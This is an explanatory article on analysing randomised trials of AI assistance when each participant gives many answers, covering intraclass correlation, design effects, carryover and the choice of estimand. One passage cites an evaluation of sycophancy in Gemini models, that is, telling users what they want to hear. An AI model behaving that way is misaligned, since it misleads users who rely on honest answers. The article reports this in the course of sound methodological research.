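# Analysing randomised trials of AI assistance when each participant answers many questions

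## What these trials measure and why many answers from one person are not many people

A randomised trial of AI assistance measures how access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI, give everyone the same tasks and compare the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which makes 33 recommendations for such experiments, defines them as trials "measuring the causal effect of AI access or use on a given outcome". Many people in AI policy call them human uplift studies, where uplift means the improvement that the AI brings. They differ from benchmarks, in which researchers score the AI's own answers.

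Researchers run trials so that they can assign AI assistance at random. People who choose to use AI tools tend to be more skilled or more motivated than those who don't, so in a simple comparison of users with non-users, some of that difference would look like an effect of the AI.

In most of these trials, each person does several tasks. Twenty answers from one person are weaker evidence about people in general than one answer from each of twenty people, so an analyst who treats every answer as independent evidence will overstate the certainty of the results.

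### An ordinary trial

The second experiment (Study 1b) in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) is close to the standard pattern. The researchers recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. They randomly assigned each person to a group that could consult an AI on every question or a group that could not. Both groups answered the same six questions and could decline to answer. The researchers expected people with the AI to decline less often. They analysed complete submissions from 310 people.

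Each of those 310 people is a participant. The two groups are the arms of the trial, meaning the conditions that researchers compare. A response is one participant's result on one question, so the trial produced 310 × 6 = 1,860 responses. The unit of randomisation is what researchers randomly assign to an arm. In this trial it was the participant, who kept the same condition for all six questions. Researchers can also randomise individual questions, so that one person answers some with the AI and some without.

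Pay and effort vary widely. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports a trial about clarifying questions in which both arms used a language model. Participants worked through three scenarios in a median of 17 minutes for £3, plus 20p that the researchers had promised for careful answers. Of the 188 people who finished, eight failed the attention checks, which left 90 in each arm. In the more demanding *Confirmation bias* trial, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 192 Prolific participants £18.16 each for roughly an hour, most of it spent on instructions, follow-up tests and four hard questions in fields such as medicine and contract law.

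The score depends on the task. A factual question is scored as right or wrong, and a piece of design work by how many minutes it took. In the simplest analysis, the researchers average the scores in each arm and take the difference between the averages as their estimate of the effect of AI assistance.

### Who runs them and what rests on the results

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, of which 149 were medical. Before a hospital installs a tool, it wants to know whether doctors make better decisions with it, and the algorithm's accuracy alone does not show that.

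Trials of general-purpose AI systems are newer, and the organisations running them are more mixed. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running human uplift studies. Thirteen worked at universities or independent research institutes, one for a government and one for an AI company. Companies probably do more of this work than one interviewee suggests, since Paskov and colleagues attribute the low number to limits on what firms may disclose. The table of earlier work in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a 2024 OpenAI trial with 100 people and a 2025 Anthropic trial with eight, both on biological risk.

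The stakes are highest when trials measure risk. Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees looked at whether AI could help someone do serious harm. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks of basic laboratory work of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus, some with language models and some with only the internet. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an account by one of the people who ran the trial. The models showed signs of helping at individual steps but had no significant effect on whether people completed all three core tasks. This surprised most of the experts who had forecast the result, and several lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. The trial tested the models of mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about later ones. Results like this can still feed directly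 into decisions. The same account proposes running large trials about twice a year, so that companies can check their quicker tests against them and tighten a model's safeguards if a trial shows the need.

Other trials test methods of oversight, meaning ways for people to check the work of an AI that knows more than they do. Recchia and colleagues had half of their participants read the AI's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. This did not improve overall accuracy, which is a reason not to rely on the method in that simple form. Other trials test claims about productivity. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) timed people on design tasks to find out whether AI made them faster. A company could use the result to sell a tool or to decide whether to buy one.

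In all of these cases, readers need to know the size of the effect and how far chance could have moved it. Repeated answers from the same people distort the estimate of the second.

### Standard errors, confidence intervals and p-values

It is easiest to begin with a trial that has no repeated answers. Suppose 100 people each answer one question without an AI, and 60 get it right. Another 100 people from the same population would probably not score exactly 60. The standard error is the typical size of that wobble: roughly how far an estimate would land from the true value, on average, if the researchers could rerun the trial many times with new people. For a proportion *p* among *n* independent responses it is

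√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 percentage points. Because *n* sits under a square root, the researchers would need 400 people to halve it.

A 95% confidence interval runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to about two above, here from 50% to 70%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that if researchers computed such intervals repeatedly, in valid applications, 95% of them would contain the true value. The 95% describes the procedure, not the chance that one particular interval contains the true value. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that a high proportion of people questioned in studies overstate how certain it is that the interval contains the true value.

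If a second arm of 100 different people answers the same question with an AI and 75 get it right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Both averages have sampling error, so the standard error of the difference combines the two: √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 100) ≈ 0.065. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is wide, from about 2 to 28 points, but it excludes zero.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the AI had no effect and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. Here it is about 0.02. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less. A p-value of 0.02 does not mean there is a 2% chance that the AI has no effect, because the calculation already assumes that it has none.

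Greenland and colleagues point out that a small p-value is a sign that at least one of the assumptions behind it fits the data badly, but it cannot show which one. One assumption is that the AI has no effect. Another is that the responses are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help to predict another. Independence is usually a reasonable assumption when each person gives one answer, but it is usually false when each person gives six or twenty, and the software's output may give no sign of the problem. An analysis that treats all responses as independent is called a naive analysis.

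### Why a second answer adds less

*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) uses height as an example. Measuring ten unrelated people gives ten independent pieces of information about the population's average height, but measuring one person ten times gives only one.

One person's answers to different questions vary more than repeated measurements of their height, but they are still correlated. This is because people differ in what they know, how hard they try, how well they read English and how well they use an AI. A participant who has answered the first nine questions correctly will probably get the tenth right too, so that answer adds much less information than the first answer from a new participant.

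Statisticians call a group of responses that resemble each other a cluster. In these trials, a cluster is nearly always all the responses from one participant. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance as the share of the total variation in responses that lies between participants, from 0 to 1. At 0, participants are interchangeable, and a second answer from the same person is as informative as an answer from someone new. At 1, each participant is either always right or always wrong, so answers after the first add no information.

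A made-up population shows how an in-between value can arise. Suppose half the people are strong, with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, and half are weak, with a 40% chance. The average is 60%, so the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of a right-or-wrong response is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each person's rate is 0.2 above or below the average, so the variance between people is 0.2² = 0.04. The intraclass correlation is 0.04 / 0.24, or about 0.17. This may look small, even though strong people are twice as likely as weak people to answer a question correctly.

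Collecting more answers from each person is no substitute for recruiting more people, because all of a person's answers go to the same arm. Suppose ten strong participants, who average 80%, and ten weak ones, who average 40%, are randomly assigned to two arms of ten, and one arm gets an AI that has no effect on scores. The strong participants split five and five only about a third of the time. Otherwise, one arm gets at least six of them. With a split of six and four, the expected scores are 64% and 56%, a gap of 8 points that has nothing to do with the AI. Asking each participant 2,000 questions instead of 20 would measure that gap more precisely, but shrinking it requires more participants.

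Lazic imagines measuring two rats ten times each, where the true population average is 50. An analyst who treats the 20 measurements as independent gets a 95% confidence interval from 32.9 to 40.2, which is narrow and misses the true value. An analyst who first averages each rat's measurements, and so works with two numbers, gets an interval from −46.3 to 119.4. This interval is too wide to be of practical use, but it correctly reflects how little one can learn about all rats from two. The intraclass correlation in this example is 0.83, far higher than one would expect for quiz answers, so the two analyses differ more here than they would in a typical AI trial.

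Large totals can hide the same difficulty. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a randomised trial in Kenya of AI Consult, a tool that checks the work of clinical officers as they see patients. The trial covered nearly 10,000 patient encounters, but they took place in 16 clinics, and each officer saw many patients. An officer who is careful with one patient is careful with most of the others. Wang and Baiocchi note that in such trials researchers often measure the outcomes of someone other than the person who receives the assistance, which makes it easy to count patients and forget the clinicians. According to *Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research*, the unit that researchers randomise and the unit that they observe are the same only when each randomised unit supplies a single outcome.

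### One hundred participants and two thousand responses

In a hypothetical trial, researchers recruit 100 participants, close to the median of 110 in the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed. They randomly assign 50 to work with an AI and 50 to work without one. Everyone answers the same 20 questions, and each answer is scored as right or wrong.

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
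| Participants | 50 | 50 |
| Questions per participant | 20 | 20 |
| Responses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct responses | 600 | 650 |
| Percentage correct | 60% | 65% |

The gain is 5 percentage points. How sure we can be that the AI produced it, rather than chance, depends on whether the trial holds 2,000 pieces of evidence, 100, or some number in between. That number depends on the intraclass correlation. Statisticians describe the correlation's influence with the design effect, the factor by which it multiplies the variance of an estimate.

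Two remedies affect how far that 5-point figure can be trusted. Generalised estimating equations (GEE) are a regression method that corrects the stated uncertainty. The analyst specifies which responses came from which participant, and the software calculates the standard error from the variation between participants. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* used GEE in this way, with each participant as a cluster. Pre-registration is a public, dated record of the hypotheses and the analysis, made before anyone sees the data. It limits the researchers' freedom to choose an analysis because they like its result.

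Pre-registration and generalised estimating equations (GEE) address different problems. If a pre-registered analysis treats the 2,000 responses as independent, its confidence interval will still be too narrow, even if researchers follow the plan exactly. GEE, even when used correctly, doesn't correct for trying a dozen outcomes and reporting the one with the smallest p-value, which is then much weaker evidence than it appears.

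## Choosing what to randomise and which effect to estimate

In the hypothetical trial of 100 people, each participant either had the AI for all 20 questions or never had it. The researchers could instead have given everyone the AI on ten randomly chosen questions and not on the other ten. Either way, they would collect 2,000 responses and report a difference in percentage correct. The two differences could be unequal even in a very large trial, because someone who has just answered nine questions with an AI may approach the tenth differently than if they had never used it.

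Before researchers choose what to randomise, they should define the estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate. "The effect of AI on accuracy" is too vague. A full definition specifies the population, the two conditions to compare, and how researchers score and average the outcome. An example is the difference in percentage correct, among US adults on Prolific, between having the AI on all 20 questions and having it on none, with every participant counting equally.

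### Four ways to assign the AI

The most common choice is a parallel design, which randomises participants and keeps each one in the same arm throughout. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* randomly assigned 92 practising physicians to work through five cases using conventional resources, with or without GPT-4. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 physicians for two months to either usual care or one of two AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Participants in the control arm never get the AI from the researchers, so earlier assistance in the trial cannot affect their unassisted work. However, the arms contain different people, whose differences in ability add noise to the comparison.

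Researchers can remove much of the noise by randomising which questions each participant answers with the AI. A participant's ability affects their answers both with the AI and without it, so comparing participants with themselves cancels most of the difference between people, and the trial needs fewer of them. But each participant then has to switch back and forth between working with the AI and working without it.

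A crossover also puts each participant through every condition, but in blocks, with several tasks done with the AI and then several without, or the reverse. Researchers usually counterbalance the order, so that each condition comes early for some participants and late for others. Otherwise practice would favour the condition that always came last, and tiredness would favour the one that always came first.

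The rarest design staggers when assistance starts and stops. Some participants begin without the AI and gain it partway through, while others begin with it and lose it. This lets researchers see how people change as they get used to the AI and what happens after it is taken away.

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed the designs of 274 trials (they call participants "decision-makers"). Researchers randomised participants in 189 trials (124 parallel and 65 crossover) and single decisions or blocks of decisions in 52. The trials that randomised decisions were much smaller, with a median of about 28 participants, compared with about 100 in those that randomised participants. Only 51 of the 274 trials (18.6%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or lasted after the AI was removed, although all 274 exposed at least one person to the algorithm more than once. These counts are approximate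 because an AI tool did the searching, screening and first round of data extraction. One author then corrected its entries, including 95 on trial design.

### Carryover

Carryover occurs when using the AI earlier changes how a person works later. A participant might pick up a fact or a way of structuring an answer and reuse it when working without the AI. They might also put in less effort.

Counterbalancing does not remove carryover. Suppose participants score 70% with an AI, 60% without it if they have not yet used it in the trial, and 64% without it if they have just used it, because they learned something. In a crossover where half the participants work unassisted first, the average score without the AI is 62%, so the estimated gain is 8 points. The gain for people who have not yet used the AI is 10 points. Recruiting more participants would make the estimate more precise, but it would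 still centre on 8.

One check is to compare participants on their first block only, before anyone has switched. This recovers the 10 points, but it discards half the responses and turns the crossover back into a parallel trial.

The statistical methods for repeated answers do not solve the problem of carryover either. They correct the uncertainty around an estimate, whereas carryover shifts the estimate itself. For this reason, Wang and Baiocchi did not count a trial among the 51 merely because its analysts had adjusted for correlation within participants.

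### Global, immediate, habituation and skilling effects

If the effect of the AI can change as participants use it, "the effect of the AI" can mean several things. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, each at a given point in a series of tasks. The table applies them to question 20 of an invented trial, where participants who have never had the AI score 60%, those who have had it on every question score 65%, those who get it for the first time score 70%, and those who had it on the first 19 questions and then lost it score 57%.

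| Effect | Participants who... | compared with those who... | On question 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | have had the AI on every question | have never had it | 65 − 60 = +5 |
| Immediate | get the AI for the first time | have never had it | 70 − 60 = +10 |
| Habituation | have had the AI on every question | get it for the first time | 65 − 70 = −5 |
| Skilling | had the AI until now and lose it | have never had it | 57 − 60 = −3 |

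The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, here 10 − 5 = 5. A parallel trial estimates this effect, which is the right one for deciding whether to give everybody the tool. But an AI that helps by a steady 5 points would have the same global effect. In the invented trial, the AI helps by 10 points at first and half of that benefit then wears off, so its makers would want to find out why. People may have begun to accept its answers without thinking, or to ignore them. The trial data are not enough to tell which happened, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews.

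The opposite pattern, a harmful immediate effect and a positive habituation effect, suggests that people need time to learn the tool. A short trial would make such a tool look worse than it is, and training before the first real task might avoid the early harm.

A negative skilling effect is a precise version of the worry that people lose abilities by relying on AI. "Never had it" can only mean never within the trial, because many participants now arrive with plenty of experience of AI, which no design can remove by randomisation.

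### Why randomising single questions can give a biased estimate

When researchers randomise each question with equal chances, participants have the AI on about half of the questions, so at any point in the trial they have about half as much experience with it as people who always have it. The global effect compares full experience with none, and no participant stays at either level for long. Wang and Baiocchi prove that if more exposure always pushes outcomes in the same direction, simply comparing assisted with unassisted responses gives a biased estimate of the average global effect. They also work out the bias for three ways in which behaviour might change.

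One is growing automation bias, where people agree with the AI more and more often, whether or not it is right. Take questions with two possible answers and an AI that is right 80% of the time. Suppose people's own answers match the AI's 60% of the time when they can't see its recommendation. When they first see recommendations the match rises to 70%, and after long use it reaches 90%. A person is correct either by agreeing with a right recommendation or by disagreeing with a wrong one, so accuracy is

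- never with the AI: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%
- always with the AI, after long use: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%
- with the AI on half the questions, where agreement reaches only 80%: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

The global effect is 18 points, but the trial that randomises questions finds 12. It understates the benefit because, with an AI this good, agreeing with it more often raises accuracy on average. If the AI were right less than half the time, the trial would understate the harm.

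Under alert fatigue, people trust the AI less each time they catch it making a mistake. Participants who have the AI on half the questions see half as many mistakes, so they trust it more than permanent users would, and the trial overstates its benefit. If mistakes cut agreement by 4 points among permanent users and by 2 among half-time users, the AI looks 1.2 points better than it is. This effect depends on quick feedback, so there is less reason to expect it in a paid online quiz that never reveals the right answers.

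In gradual calibration, people learn over time when to trust the AI. If long use makes them 20 percentage points more likely to follow it when it is right and 20 points less likely when it is wrong, this adds 20 points to a permanent user's accuracy, however accurate the AI is. Half-time users gain only 10 points, so the trial misses the other 10.

These models are stylised, as Wang and Baiocchi say. The models also assume that using the AI doesn't change unassisted work. If it does, the unassisted responses are distorted as well.

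In a short trial the bias can be small. Suppose that in the automation-bias example each question moves a person's habits a tenth of the way towards what their latest experience would produce. By Wang and Baiocchi's formula, randomising questions would then understate the average global effect over the trial by about 1.3 points with six questions and 3.4 points with twenty, approaching the full 6 points only in a long trial. With a handful of questions, a researcher might reasonably accept this bias in order to recruit fewer people. If people will have the AI on only some of their tasks, the half-time figure is the one to estimate, because a trial that provides the AI on some tasks matches real use better than a parallel trial would.

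### The stepped double wedge and what it costs

To estimate all four effects without this bias, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design. Some participants always have the AI and some never do. Others start without it and gain it at question 2, 3, 4 or later, and the rest start with it and lose it at one of those questions. On any given question, the researchers can then directly compare people with each of the four histories in the table.

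Estimates from this design have a larger variance. With five questions there are ten schedules: always having the AI, never having it, starting at one of four points, or stopping at one of four points. Suppose researchers divide 100 participants equally among them. On question 2, 80 of the 100 have so far had the AI either always or never, and can contribute to the estimate of the global effect. By question 5, only 20 can. The estimate of the skilling effect on question 5 compares ten people who have just lost the AI with ten who never had it, using one response from each. If about 60% of the responses are correct, the standard error is √(0.24 / 10 + 0.24 / 10) ≈ 0.22, or 22 percentage points, which is too imprecise to be useful. Wang and Baiocchi derive a better division than equal groups, and researchers can average over questions, but they still have to spread participants across many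 schedules.

Their simulations compare the double wedge's total error, from bias and chance together, with that of randomising single decisions. Under automation bias, the double wedge had the lower error only with more than roughly 175 participants when long use raised agreement by 20 points, and more than about 3,700 when it raised agreement by 5. Under alert fatigue, it needed more than 5,800 even in the strongest case they tried. The median trial in their review had 89 participants. A team that wants only the global effect should therefore randomise participants to always or never have AI assistance, which avoids the bias and uses data from every participant on every question.

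A less demanding design uses the same definitions. Researchers could start 50 participants with the AI and 50 without it, keep them in those conditions for 15 questions, and then switch a random half of each group. The first 15 questions are an ordinary parallel trial with all 100 people. On question 16, each of the four histories has 25 participants, which is still few, but the main comparison is only slightly weakened.

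Wang and Baiocchi developed their framework for algorithms that give one fixed recommendation. They place large language models outside it because a chatbot's output depends on the user's prompts and may adapt to the user over time, although they expect the same concepts to apply. They also assume that participants don't influence one another. Colleagues who share an office may pass on tips, or even the AI's answers, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of randomisation to account for such contact. In practice that means assigning each office or class as a whole to one arm, which is rarely necessary when participants are strangers recruited online.

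### A crossover with 101 physicians

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested whether AI helps generalist physicians with questions that they would normally send to a specialist. They enrolled 105 physicians and analysed 101, after excluding two with incomplete cases and two who had spent extreme amounts of time on a case. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases, two in each of three conditions:

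- conventional resources, meaning internet search and medical reference works but no AI
- a chat interface to GPT-5.4
- any resource they liked, including AI.

That makes 101 × 6 = 606 responses, 202 per condition. The order was counterbalanced. Specialists had rated the possible actions for each case, and an automated grader compared every plan with those ratings. Appropriate actions raised the score, while inappropriate or missing ones lowered it, and errors that could do more harm lowered it more.

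A crossover makes sense here because physicians' time is expensive and their skills vary. Each physician also answers only six cases, which leaves little time for habits to form. Still, a physician who has just read two of GPT-5.4's answers may write a fuller plan for the next unassisted case. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that counterbalancing and adjusting for case order do not fully eliminate this carryover.

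Their main analysis was by intention to treat: they compared responses by assigned condition, whether or not the physician used the AI. The estimand is therefore the effect of offering AI to physicians, some of whom will ignore it. They fitted a mixed model, a regression that gave each physician and each case its own deviation from the average, and adjusted for case order and for characteristics such as specialty and experience. Scores were higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources (p < 0.05 for each, corrected for two comparisons). They describe the gains as modest and show their size only in a chart.

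Many physicians did ignore the chatbot, so Wu and colleagues added an as-treated comparison, which groups responses by what the physician did. A response counted as AI-assisted if the physician sent the chatbot at least one message or reported using an AI, and all responses from the conventional condition went into the no-AI group. The gap was larger in this comparison, with a p-value below 0.001.

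That larger gap can't be read as the benefit of using the AI, because chance decided who was offered it but the physicians decided whether to open it. Even a useless AI could appear to help if better physicians opened it more often. In a hypothetical trial of such an AI, half the physicians are careful and average 70 points, and the rest average 50. When AI is allowed, the careful ones open it on 80% of their cases and the others on 20%. The responses written with AI then average 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66 points. Those written without it, where it was allowed, average 54, and the conventional condition averages 60. If these last two groups are the same size, pooling them gives 57, so the useless AI appears to add 9 points. The bias could also run the other way, if physicians turned to the AI mainly on cases they found hard. Wu and colleagues call the comparison exploratory and non-causal for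 these reasons, and its tiny p-value does not make it causal.

### Averaging over participants or over responses

Every physician in that trial completed six cases, so averaging over physicians and averaging over responses give each physician the same weight. The two averages can differ when people complete different numbers of tasks.

Suppose participants have an hour to answer as many questions as they can. Half are fast and answer 30, and half are slow and answer 10. The AI raises accuracy by 2 points for the fast ones and by 10 for the slow ones, without changing anyone's speed.

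- Average over participants: (2 + 10) / 2 = 6 points.
- Average over responses: (30 × 2 + 10 × 10) / 40 = 4 points.

Both figures are correct, but they estimate different estimands. The 6-point gain is the AI's average effect per person, which someone assessing whether it makes novices more capable would want. The 4-point gain is its average effect per piece of work. A clinic more interested in the effect on its patients than on its clinicians would choose the average per piece of work, because a clinician who sees three times as many patients affects three times as many people.

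The problem is worse if the AI changes how many questions people answer. Suppose half the participants are fast, and they score 80% and answer 30 questions with or without the AI. The other half are slow, and they always score 40% but answer 10 questions without the AI and 30 with it. Nobody's accuracy changes, so the average over participants is 60% in both arms. But the average over responses is (30 × 80 + 10 × 40) / 40 = 70% without the AI and 60% with it. The AI appears to lower accuracy by 10 points, when it only helped slow people answer more questions. Giving everyone the same fixed set of questions avoids this problem, provided they finish it. If the number has to vary, researchers should say in advance which average they mean, and report the number of responses as a separate outcome.

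### A rule for matching the design to the question

The participants being compared should have the same histories of AI use as the people the question is about. For example, a trial to compare permanent users with people who never use the AI needs some participants who have it throughout and others who never have it.

| Question | Design |
|---|---|
| Should we give everyone this AI? | Randomise participants to always or never |
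| Does the benefit grow or fade with use? | Add participants who start using the AI late |
| Do people get worse at working without it? | Take the AI away from some participants, and compare them with people who never had it |
| Does the AI help on isolated tasks, when participants are scarce and carryover is unlikely? | Randomise questions within participants, or use a counterbalanced crossover |
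| Does it help people who work closely together? | Randomise whole teams, classes or clinics |

When researchers can't tell whether carryover will matter, randomising participants is the safer choice. It usually takes more people, but researchers can calculate how many more before the trial begins. If they randomise only single questions, they may have no clear sign of how far carryover has shifted their estimate.

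## How much a naive analysis overstates confidence

In the hypothetical trial of 100 people, a naive analysis of the 2,000 responses and a correct one both estimate a gain from 60% to 65% of questions answered correctly. But the naive analysis gives a standard error that is too small, by an amount that depends on how many questions each participant answers and how strongly answers from the same participant are correlated.

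### Deriving the design effect

Suppose one participant gives *m* responses, each with variance σ². If the responses are independent, their total has variance *m*σ². If they are positively correlated, the variance is larger, because the participant's deviations from the average tend to be in the same direction and so cancel less.

How much larger depends on the covariance, which measures how far two responses vary together. In the earlier population of strong and weak people, who answer 80% and 40% of questions correctly, the chance that one person gets two questions right is (0.8² + 0.4²) / 2 = 0.40. If the two answers were independent, it would be 0.6² = 0.36. The difference, 0.04, is the covariance. Dividing it by the variance of a single response, σ² = 0.24, gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.17. The covariance between two responses from one participant is therefore ICC × σ².

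The variance of a total is the sum of the separate variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. Since *m* responses form *m*(*m* − 1) / 2 pairs,

variance of the total = *m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1) × ICC × σ².

Dividing by *m*² turns the total into an average:

variance of the average = (σ² / *m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC].

If the responses were independent, the variance would be σ² / *m*, so the factor in square brackets is the design effect. Averaging over all the participants in an arm divides both variances by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. The ratio also holds for the difference between two arms if the intraclass correlation is about the same in both.

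The design effect therefore runs from 1, at an intraclass correlation of 0, to *m*, at a correlation of 1.

### The 5-point gain reconsidered

The naive standard error of the gain is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. The p-value is 0.02 and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 9.2 points. On these figures, most researchers would report that the AI helps.

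Now suppose that the intraclass correlation is 0.10. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.10 = 2.9. Because the standard error is the square root of the variance, it grows by a factor of √2.9 ≈ 1.7, to 3.7 points. The p-value rises to 0.17, and the interval widens to between −2.2 and 12.2 points. The trial's 2,000 responses provide about as much information as 2,000 / 2.9 ≈ 690 independent ones.

The trial is too small to tell whether the AI helps, since the interval includes both a small loss and a gain of 12 points. Even an intraclass correlation of just over 0.02 would push the p-value above 0.05.

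### False positives

If the AI has no effect, a test at the 5% level should give a significant result in only 5% of trials. In a trial of this size where both arms average 60%, a gap is significant in the naive test if it exceeds about 4.3 points, which is 1.96 times the naive standard error of 2.2 points. With an intraclass correlation of 0.10, the true standard error is 3.7 points, so a gap of 4.3 points is only 1.15 standard errors from zero. Chance alone produces a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 25% of the time.

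The table repeats the calculation for other correlations. The middle columns show what happens to the observed 5-point gain, and the last column shows how often the naive test would find an effect if there were none.

| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Correct standard error (points) | Correct p-value | False-positive rate of the naive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.02 | 5% |
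| 0.01 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.03 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 3.0 | 0.10 | 16% |
| 0.10 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 0.17 | 25% |
| 0.17 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 0.26 | 34% |
| 0.30 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 0.37 | 45% |

Recruiting more participants does not lower the false positive rate of a naive analysis, because it shrinks the naive standard error and the true one in the same proportion. If each participant answers 20 questions, a naive analysis of 10,000 participants is as prone to false positives as one of 100.

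Giving each participant more questions to get more data makes a false positive more likely if the analysis is naive. With an intraclass correlation of 0.10, the false-positive rate is about 11% for six questions per participant, 25% for 20 and 55% for 100. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, likewise warns that wrongly assuming independence can cause much larger errors when clusters are large.

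### When each participant works both with and without the AI

The formula so far assumes that a participant's responses all belong to one arm. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a more general approximation:

1 + (*m* − 1) × (ICC of the predictor) × (ICC of the outcome).

The outcome is whether a response is correct, and the predictor is whether the participant had the AI for that question. In a parallel design, each participant stays in the same condition for every question, so the predictor's within-participant correlation is 1 and the formula reduces to the simpler one.

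If each participant instead has the AI on ten randomly chosen questions out of 20, the correlation of the predictor is slightly negative. For any given question, nine of the other 19 share its condition and ten have the opposite condition, so the correlation is (9 − 10) / 19 = −1/19. The factor becomes 1 + 19 × (−1/19) × ICC, or 1 − ICC.

A factor below 1 means that the naive standard error is too large, because the naive formula counts differences in ability as noise even though they cancel out of this comparison. With an intraclass correlation of 0.10, the true standard error is about 2.05 points rather than 2.2, and the naive test gives false positives about 4% of the time instead of 5%. The naive test will also miss some real effects that a test using the true standard error would detect.

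A simulation in *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) shows that a naive analysis can both overstate and understate confidence in the same data. The data have 40 clusters of ten observations, with an intraclass correlation of 0.77. For a predictor that is constant within each cluster, the true variance is 7.94 times the naive one, or about 1 + 9 × 0.77. For a predictor that varies only within clusters, it is 0.23 times the naive one, or about 1 − 0.77.

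Many studies fall between these extremes. *Design effect in multicenter studies* (Vierron and Giraudeau, 2009) derives the design effect for studies in which patients at the same hospital resemble each other. In one example, ten hospitals have different numbers of patients, a quarter of all patients are in the first of two groups, and the intraclass correlation is 0.10. The design effect is 0.91 if every hospital has roughly that share, 1.48 if the share varies widely, and 4.28 if each hospital's patients are all in one group. Similarly, if participants in an AI trial choose when to open the chatbot, some will use it on nearly every question and others hardly at all, so a comparison of responses by actual use will have a design effect between the extremes.

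The simple formula is easy to apply to a comparison it doesn't fit. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an evaluation of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Google's Gemini models, analysed 8,830 responses to 350 prompts as if they were independent. It reports an intraclass correlation by prompt of 0.171 and a design effect of 5.15, and warns that its confidence intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow. That correction suits a rate averaged over all responses. But every model received the same prompts, so much of the variation between prompts cancels when one model is compared with another. For those comparisons, the naive intervals may be too wide, unless the gap between models varies a lot from prompt to prompt. Differences in question difficulty cancel in the same way in the 100-person trial, because both arms answer the same 20 questions.

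### When the benefit varies between people

The factor 1 − ICC applies only if the AI helps everyone equally. If it helps some people and hinders others, a trial's result depends partly on who the researchers happened to recruit, and the naive standard error leaves this out.

Suppose the AI raises accuracy by 15 points for half of all people and lowers it by 15 for the other half, so that its average effect is zero. With 100 participants, ten questions in each condition, average accuracy of 60% and an intraclass correlation of 0.10, the variance of the estimated effect has two parts:

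- differences in benefit between people: 0.15² / 100 = 0.000225
- everything else: 0.9 × 0.24 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000) = 0.000432.

The two parts of the variance add up to 0.000657, compared with a naive variance of 0.00048, so the factor is 1.4 rather than 0.9. The naive test's false-positive rate is about 9%. With 50 questions in each condition, that rate would be about 28%, because asking more questions shrinks only the second part of the variance.

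Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*, simulated this problem for neuroscience experiments that apply both conditions within each animal. When the effect was the same in every animal, ignoring the clustering of observations by animal never produced too many false positives, but it could reduce power, by about 25% in a small experiment with a weak effect and an intraclass correlation of 0.50. When the effect varied between animals but averaged zero, tests that ignored this variation gave false positives in up to about 20% to 50% of simulated experiments, depending on how much the effect varied and how many observations each animal supplied.

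People differ in how well they use an AI, so the benefit probably varies from person to person. Researchers who randomise questions within participants therefore can't assume the naive test is conservative.

### Four people and 399 conversations

It can be hard to judge a naive test from outside, as a published analysis of chat transcripts shows. The transcripts come from an experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which tested whether people can get reliable answers from an unreliable AI. On multiple-choice exam questions, participants averaged 57% correct alone and 75% when they could chat with a model that scored 57% by itself.

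Before running their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts to find out where this gain came from. Participants sent an average of 4.52 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.60 in those that ended in a wrong one (t(397) = 2.51, p = 0.013). They were also less likely to be correct if they sent more than one message (chi-squared = 4.15, p = 0.042). Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, which would be a poor way to oversee an AI that knows much more than its user.

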